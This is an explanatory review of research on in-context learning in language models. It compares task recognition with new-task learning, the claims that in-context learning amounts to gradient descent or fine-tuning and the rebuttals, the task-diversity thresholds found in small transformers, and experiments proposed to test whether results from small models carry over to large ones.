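Suppose a model has learned two tasks in training, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. From training, it assigns a probability of 0.75 to the capital task and 0.25 to the other. To allow for mistakes in the text, each task produces its own city with probability 0.9 and the other task's city with probability 0.1. The prompt ends with "Turkey:", whose capital is Ankara and whose largest city is Istanbul.

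| Examples before "Turkey:" | Probability of the largest-city task | Probability of "Istanbul" | Loss on "Istanbul" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Greece: Athens | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The same, then Canada: Toronto | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| The same, then Brazil: São Paulo | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

Athens is both the capital and the largest city of Greece, so the first example doesn't change the odds. Toronto is nine times as likely under the largest-city task as under the capital task, which raises the odds of the largest-city task from 1:3 to 3:1. São Paulo raises them to 27:1. The model's top answer changes from "Ankara" to "Istanbul", and both accuracy and loss improve.

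It seems natural to call this recognition, because the model knew both tasks beforehand. But if the two candidates are instead "European countries are wug and Asian countries are zop" and the reverse, "Greece: wug" shifts the odds between them by the same arithmetic, and most people would call this learning, because no training text contained either rule. The two cases differ in whether the model had stored the winning rule as a unit or put it together from a familiar grouping and a new assignment of words.

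A Stanford AI Lab post on the theory describes the prompt as "locating" a concept acquired in training, but also says the model has effectively "learned" the concept once the probability concentrates on it. The post discusses a result by Frieda Rong, in which GPT-3 performed almost perfectly on an artificial task that mapped sports to animals and vegetables to sports. It suggests that a concept may have separate parts, such as a meaning and an operation like swapping, so Bayesian updating could reach new combinations of known parts.

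However, updating can't raise the probability of a rule whose prior probability is zero, whatever the examples show. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. The networks learned to use examples, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of those examples. When the prompts came from five other concepts, in-context learning failed. At the other extreme, the candidates in regression experiments like those of Garg and colleagues are all the linear functions of 20 numbers, and updating over that range looks much more like ordinary learning.

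Xie and colleagues also prove that prediction becomes optimal with enough examples, provided each example supplies more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. Inputs and format count as evidence along with the input-label pairs, which is consistent with random labels lowering performance only slightly. The small models' response to reversed labels is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the two-task example, each informative pair multiplied the odds by nine, so at that rate 32 reversed labels would multiply the odds of a reversed task by about 10³⁰. A model that still ignores them either gives reversal practically no prior probability or isn't weighing the labels as the theory assumes.

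### A formal definition and a large test

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes his definition from PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", a standard mathematical theory of learning from examples. In his version, a learner has learned a task if its error is very likely to be small on new data, even when the new data has a different distribution from the examples:

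Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. The theory doesn't restrict how the learner works or require it to change its weights. A model with fixed weights and examples in its prompt can therefore count as a learner, and de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. This shows that the definition can apply to such a model, but someone still has to test whether the model meets the bound on a particular task.

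The definition also doesn't exclude recognition. In the ordinary theory, a learner may choose from a finite list of H candidate rules. If one of them is correct and the examples contain no errors, (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, and the learner can pick any rule that fits them all. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 37 examples for two candidates and 169 for a million. Choosing between two known tasks is therefore a small learning problem. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) uses a framework of the same type and proves that a model can efficiently pick up tasks that were mixed together in its training data, but it describes the result as "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

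De Wynter's experiments covered nine artificial tasks and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%. For five tasks he also trained simple conventional methods, such as decision trees. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the models' figures averaged for the best type of prompt:

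| Task | Language models | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94 | 87 |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81 | 84 |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80 | 95 |
| Check the result of stack operations | 73 | 72 |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61 | 72 |

The averages for the last two tasks leave out models that ran out of tokens. Guessing would score about 50% on these tasks. When the models had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, they averaged 16%.

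In de Wynter's experiments, average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most few-shot studies use. Replacing the words of the instructions with random words lowered accuracy at first, but with enough examples it came close to that of ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell as the test data moved away from the distribution of the examples, especially when prompts made the model write out intermediate steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form of it.

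That verdict rests partly on a stricter standard than PAC learning, which normally draws the examples and the test data from the same distribution and so would not count failure on shifted data against the learner. The conventional methods also got worse on shifted data in every task but one, yet methods such as decision trees are still accepted as learning. The uneven results across similar tasks are stronger evidence of weakness.

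The tests also don't fully isolate task learning. De Wynter used artificial data so that models would have to rely on the examples, but a model could still have recognised the tasks, because counting zeros and reversing strings are textbook exercises and many of his prompts described the task. The low scores come from 2023 and 2024 models answering in a single call. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expects them to do better on these tasks but remain brittle.

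### Selecting a task or building a mapping

The two accounts make different predictions about the network's internals. If examples select a stored task, the network should have an internal state that depends on which task the prompt shows and hardly at all on the particular example pairs. Inserting that state while the model processes a query without examples should make it perform the task about as well as it already could.

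If examples build a new mapping, the state has to carry that mapping. A state taken from "Greece: wug, China: zop" should then produce "wug" when inserted into a prompt containing only "Italy:", while one taken from "Greece: zop, China: wug" should produce "zop". A model could also follow a new mapping without any such state, by comparing Italy with the countries in the prompt and copying the label of the closest match. Transplanting a state would then fail even though the model had used the new pairs, and an experimenter would have to block attention to the examples to detect that use.

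*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tested directly for task recognition. It gave models one example, such as Germany and Berlin, and checked whether the label triggered a word for the task, here "capital". This happened on some datasets but not others. With the label "negative" from a set of film reviews, "sentiment" did not clearly appear. A missing word is weak evidence that recognition failed, since a model could represent a task without naming it.

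Function vectors fit the view that the model selects a task it already knows, since they work best where the model already does well without them. Todd and colleagues combined tasks by adding and subtracting vectors, but they did the arithmetic themselves, so this doesn't show that a model assembles a new task from its prompt. The heads behind off-by-one addition are stronger evidence of that, because they apply an unusual rule that the examples introduce. However, that rule still combines two familiar operations, and these heads are not function vector heads.

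Neither Todd and colleagues nor Hendel and colleagues showed that their vectors can carry a new mapping given only in the prompt. The function-vector method would also have trouble detecting one, because it averages each head's output over many prompts for the same task. In Pan and colleagues' abstract setting, 0 means "positive" in about half the prompts and "negative" in the rest. The model only has to learn what each label means, and the average would probably lose that while keeping the information that the task concerns sentiment.

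## Whether small models trained on synthetic tasks explain language models

The clearest cases of a network learning a new rule from its prompt come from small transformers trained on linear functions, with a new function drawn for each prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single attention layer trained this way takes a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Some researchers say that language models also learn from their prompts by something like gradient descent. Others dispute this because language models train on ordinary text, which may teach a transformer something different from what regression problems teach it.

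Small models trained on synthetic tasks are easier to study than large language models. In a regression prompt, the experimenter knows the right answer and can calculate what least squares, ridge regression or a gradient step would have predicted. Nobody can calculate the best possible prediction for the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because that prediction depends on everything in the training text. A network with two layers is small enough to test every connection, which is rarely practical in a large language model. An experimenter can also change one property of the training data, such as the number of tasks, and retrain the network dozens of times. Such experiments show what a transformer can learn, but not whether a language model has learned the same thing.

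### The claim that GPT models fine-tune themselves

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the claim directly about language models. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, and concluded that in-context learning is a kind of implicit fine-tuning.

Their argument begins with a single attention head. They leave out the softmax, as von Oswald and colleagues did, and separate the tokens of the worked examples, X′, from the tokens of the query, X. The head's output for a query vector q then splits into two parts:

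output ≈ W_V X (W_K X)ᵀ q + W_V X′ (W_K X′)ᵀ q = (W₀ + ΔW) q

W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce the keys and values. W₀ is what the head would apply with no examples, and ΔW is what the examples add. Gradient descent also updates a linear layer by adding a sum of products, each pairing an error signal with an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the examples' value vectors "meta-gradients".

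This algebra holds for any weights, including random ones. In gradient descent, the error signals come from comparing the layer's output with a target, but the derivation does not require the value vectors to measure an error. The derivation shows that attention can be written as a weight update, so any evidence that GPT models do something like gradient descent has to come from the experiments.

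Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order, taking one step per example and changing only the key and value matrices. In-context learning got more than 85% of the questions right that fine-tuning had corrected. It also changed the attention layers' outputs in a somewhat similar direction. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

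The 85% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a method that answers nearly every question correctly will also get right most of the questions that any other method corrects. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy only slightly, from 70.5% with no examples to 73.9%. If in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, it was much more effective than explicit fine-tuning in this experiment.

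Dai and colleagues also built momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent, into the attention layers of a 350-million-parameter model. With examples in the prompt, the model's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as further support, but they point out that the change makes attention favour recent tokens, which other researchers had already found helpful for language modelling.

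### Similarity scores of untrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a control that the original lacked, a network with random weights, which does no in-context learning. Across the five datasets for which the paper reports this control, the average similarity between the two changes in attention output was 0.09 for both the untrained network and the trained model.

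These scores are lower than the original ones because Deutch and colleagues corrected the measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that output is z, and that in-context learning and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each √3 times as long as z. The two new outputs are then twice as long as z, and after scaling, the differences point along r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, so their cosine similarity is:

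|z|² / (2|z| × 2|z|) = 1/4

Two unrelated changes can therefore score 0.25, higher than the average for either GPT model. Without the scaling, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average over all six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The trained model still scored higher on average on a second measure, the similarity between changes in attention weights. It averaged 0.22 and the untrained model 0.15, although the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets. Training may therefore produce some resemblance to fine-tuning, but much less than the original scores suggested.

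Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural mismatch between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, its fifth layer can use only what the first four have computed. Ordinary fine-tuning sends the error backwards from the final output, so the change to the fifth layer depends on all the layers above it. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This raised the average similarity of the output changes from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of the attention changes from 0.27 to 0.34. The scores are still low, and they couldn't rule out irrelevant causes for the increases, such as the larger size of the variant's updates.

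"Gradient descent" means two different things in this literature. Von Oswald and colleagues mean gradient descent on a small linear model that exists only within the forward pass, while Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. Evidence against the second claim therefore does not refute the first, and the single-layer result does not support the second.

### The objection from training

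Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to generalizing from small models to language models. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on any task. The work on linear functions supports the first claim, but people often cite it for the second.

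The small models were trained on what Shen and colleagues call the in-context objective. Each training sequence consists of inputs and outputs of one function, the model has to predict the outputs, and the test functions come from the same family as the training functions. A model tested on linear regression, for example, was trained only on linear regression. Language models acquire the ability from text that nobody arranged into examples of a task. Shen and colleagues consider it misleading to use the same name for both abilities.

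The objection is right about what the small-model studies did not show. But training on synthetic tasks and training on ordinary text both teach a model to predict what comes next from what came before, so they differ mainly in their data, and only by degree. Web pages, for example, contain vocabulary lists and tables, which resemble the synthetic tasks. Chan and colleagues' image-label networks fall in between, since they could also have answered from what they memorized in training.

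Shen and colleagues also argue from the weights themselves. In von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer, a key matrix at the scale of LLaMA 7B would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because rotating a network's internal vectors can fill its matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what it computes. A better point is that the construction divides by the number of examples, which varies from prompt to prompt in practice, and nobody has explained how a model would come to know it. (Ordinary attention may partly solve this, since the softmax already turns a sum into an average.)

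### Order and outputs in LLaMA

To test the claim on a real model, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B between one and eight examples from four classification datasets. They then fine-tuned it on the same examples, updating either the whole model or only one layer's value matrix, their best guess at where a smaller internal model might be. They compared each version's accuracy and its ten most probable tokens.

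In-context learning and fine-tuning gave different results on every measure. Replacing the prompt with fine-tuning changed the model's top ten tokens more than reordering the examples in the prompt did. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster as examples were added. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached 36–49% accuracy, depending on the dataset, and needed 512 examples to reach 65–75%. The gap was about the same in three smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

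They also made a more general argument from order sensitivity. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models are sensitive to order, so their in-context learning can't be equivalent to standard gradient descent.

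Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. The result can then depend on their order. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the current example's output. If the outputs are 2 and then 4, w goes to 1 and then to 2.5. In the reverse order, w goes to 2 and stays there. If the model instead takes one step halfway towards the average of the outputs, w goes to 1.5 in either order.

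Shen and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They also measured order sensitivity for two methods that update on small batches, using ten orderings of eight news examples, and in-context learning was still much more sensitive. However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, measuring every 20, and sensitivity fell as fine-tuning went on. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, and order should matter most then, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the reply.

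These experiments are good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA 7B isn't equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but they are much weaker evidence about gradient descent on a small internal model. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the network never stores updated weights, and the regression is on whatever vectors the earlier layers supply. This differs from changing a real value matrix to make the model's final answers more likely. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible internal models, and that a universal equivalence may be too strong a claim to test. They conclude that the hypothesis remains open.

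### How many tasks it takes to learn a new one

Small models can also show how training data determines whether a network learns new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed list of functions. They varied the length of the list but kept the total number of training sequences the same.

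With up to about 64 functions on the list, the model behaved as if it were choosing among them. Its error on those functions closely followed that of the best possible predictor for the list, which weights each function by how well it fits the examples. The model failed on functions outside the list.

Suppose a network was trained on only two lines through the origin, with slopes 1 and 4, and the outputs contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. The squared errors add up to 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4, so slope 1 is e^7.5, or about 1,800, times as likely as slope 4. For an input of 3, the network therefore predicts almost exactly 3, whereas least squares would predict 6. More examples from the same line would further increase the odds in favor of slope 1, even though the correct slope is 2.

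When the list of training functions was long enough, the model solved functions it had never seen. In a smaller version of the network, the change came at around 2,900 (2^11.5) functions. Above that number, the model's learning curves resembled those of a model given a new function in every sequence, and training for four times as long made little difference. This fits Garg and colleagues' finding that 10,000 training functions worked nearly as well as 32 million, although the two set-ups differ.

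Raventós and colleagues stress that a model above the threshold is no longer the best predictor for its own training data. A perfect predictor would give zero probability to every function except the 2,900 in that data. The network's ability to learn new functions therefore depends on its predictions being imperfect by that standard.

Under the strict learned-procedure definition, an experimenter who tests networks only on the training functions could rank the wrong one first, because a network that can't learn anything new may have the lower error on those functions. The argument of Riechers and colleagues that good prediction implies in-context learning doesn't apply to this definition when the list of functions is fixed, because the best predictor of the training data then fails on new tasks.

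The same network, trained in the same way, either learns or recognises depending on how many tasks it has seen, so neither is a fixed property of the architecture. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, so the figure of 2,900 can't be carried over to language models.

### Two mechanisms in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal workings of networks on both sides of such a threshold. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state at every point in sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the next state is random and depends only on the current one. The training set contained K different chains, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them.

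A network can count single states or neighbouring pairs in such a sequence. In "A B A B A", B makes up two fifths of the states, but it has followed A every time. The network can then either predict directly from the counts, which also works on new chains, or use them to identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and look up that chain's stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues found all four combinations, confirming a pattern that Park and others had reported in 2024.

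Early in training, every network predicted from single-state counts. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then switched to identifying stored chains and failed on new ones. Those trained on more switched abruptly to predicting from pairs of states, which is the best method for unfamiliar chains. Many of these networks later memorised the training chains and lost their ability to handle new ones, a loss like the one Singh and colleagues observed in image-label networks. Gibson and colleagues estimate that a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains would never memorise them, but this figure is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

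The pair-counting method uses an induction head that averages what followed all earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorising method uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each neighbouring pair into a vector λ, and the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The rest of the second layer combines φ with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. Like Hendel and colleagues, the researchers call φ a task vector, and they tested it similarly. When they inserted φ from a sequence generated by one chain into the network as it read a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain.

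At the lower threshold, whether the network memorises or generalises depends on which circuit it learns faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. When Gibson and colleagues slowed down the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that reads φ cut the number of chains it could memorise by a factor of ten. Earlier papers had explained the change from memorising to generalising by speed or by capacity, and Gibson and colleagues argue that each explanation applies to a different threshold.

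Competing strategies can also help each other develop, as they did in Singh and colleagues' image-label networks.

The most important result for the definitions is that a task vector can do more than recognise stored tasks. When the training data was diverse enough and φ had room for about 100 numbers, enough for a full ten-by-ten table of probabilities, the simplified circuit had no induction head but still predicted new chains about as well as an ideal pair-counting method. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model is only recognising a task it knows, and finding an induction head doesn't show that it is learning a new one. To tell which it is doing, a researcher also has to test the model on new tasks.

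Gibson and colleagues use the term in-context learning broadly, for any case in which a network with fixed weights adapts its computation to the sequence it is reading. Memorising and generalising networks both qualify, although only the generalising ones would count under the strict definition. They measure how accurate the networks' predicted probabilities are on familiar and unfamiliar chains, and compare the results with four predictors whose behaviour they can calculate.

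They suggest that large language models may divide the work in a similar way, with early layers gathering evidence from the context and later layers applying it, but they didn't test this. Some of their results don't carry over fully even to other small networks. Their theory predicts how the induction head's formation time grows with sequence length, and the prediction held for plain gradient descent with a simple position encoding. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory doesn't capture.

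### Two ways a result can fail to transfer

A result from a small model can fail to explain language models if the small model works differently, perhaps because its training favoured an algorithm that ordinary text doesn't. It can also fail if the study measured something other than the ability in question, even if the finding is true of both kinds of model.

| Study | What it examined | What it measured | Main risk in applying it to few-shot learning in language models |
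|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | Small networks, linear functions | Match with gradient descent | The small model does something else |
| Raventós and colleagues | Small networks, regression | Error on new functions | The small model does something else |
| Gibson and colleagues | Small networks, Markov chains | Predicted probabilities on old and new chains | Both |
| Riechers and colleagues | Small networks, artificial sequences | Fall in loss on familiar sources | The study measured something else |
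| Dai and colleagues | GPT models | Similarity to fine-tuning | The study measured something else |
| Shen and colleagues | LLaMA and other language models | Difference from fine-tuning | The study measured something else |

The last two studies used real language models, so they avoid the first kind of failure. They reached opposite conclusions, but both compared in-context learning with changes to the transformer's own weights, which the work on linear functions isn't about. Shen and colleagues are right that training differs between small models and language models, but their experiments on LLaMA don't show that the difference matters.

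Riechers and colleagues' argument applies well to language models when in-context learning is defined as falling loss. It is a poor explanation only when used to account for few-shot accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small transformer on regression, but their goal was to build a fast statistical predictor, so their results don't need to apply to language models.

Both risks apply to the Markov-chain study. Its networks were never trained on text, and its task rewards tracking which state follows which, whereas answering "Cairo" requires a fact that isn't in the prompt.

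### A test on a language model

To tell the two failures apart, an experimenter could give a language model the small model's own task. The experimenter could write out Markov chains with freshly drawn probabilities as sequences of ten ordinary words, then compare the language model's predictions with those from counting single words and counting pairs. For regression, the prompts would need to use overlapping inputs, on which least squares, ridge regression and copying the nearest example give different answers. If the language model's predictions follow a different method from the small model's, the two models do the task differently.

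If the predictions agree, the next step is to find the attention heads responsible, ablate them, and measure how far accuracy falls on the synthetic Markov-chain prompts, on familiar few-shot tasks such as capitals, and on invented mappings such as "wug" and "zop". If accuracy collapses only on the Markov chains, the small model accurately describes one ability of the language model but does not explain few-shot learning. If accuracy on the invented mappings also collapses, but ablating random heads leaves it high, the small model explains something about how language models learn new tasks. Deutch and colleagues' result suggests also running any measure of internal similarity on an untrained network.

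Testing the diversity threshold requires a different experiment, because the threshold concerns training. Researchers could mix K invented mappings between countries and nonsense words into the ordinary text used to train a model of about a billion parameters, the size that Şahin and colleagues used, and then test it on mappings it has never seen. If the result carries over, a model trained with a small K should apply one of the stored mappings, and one trained with a large K should learn the new ones. But ordinary text might already teach the model to follow new mappings at any value of K, in which case the threshold would apply only to networks trained on a single kind of task.
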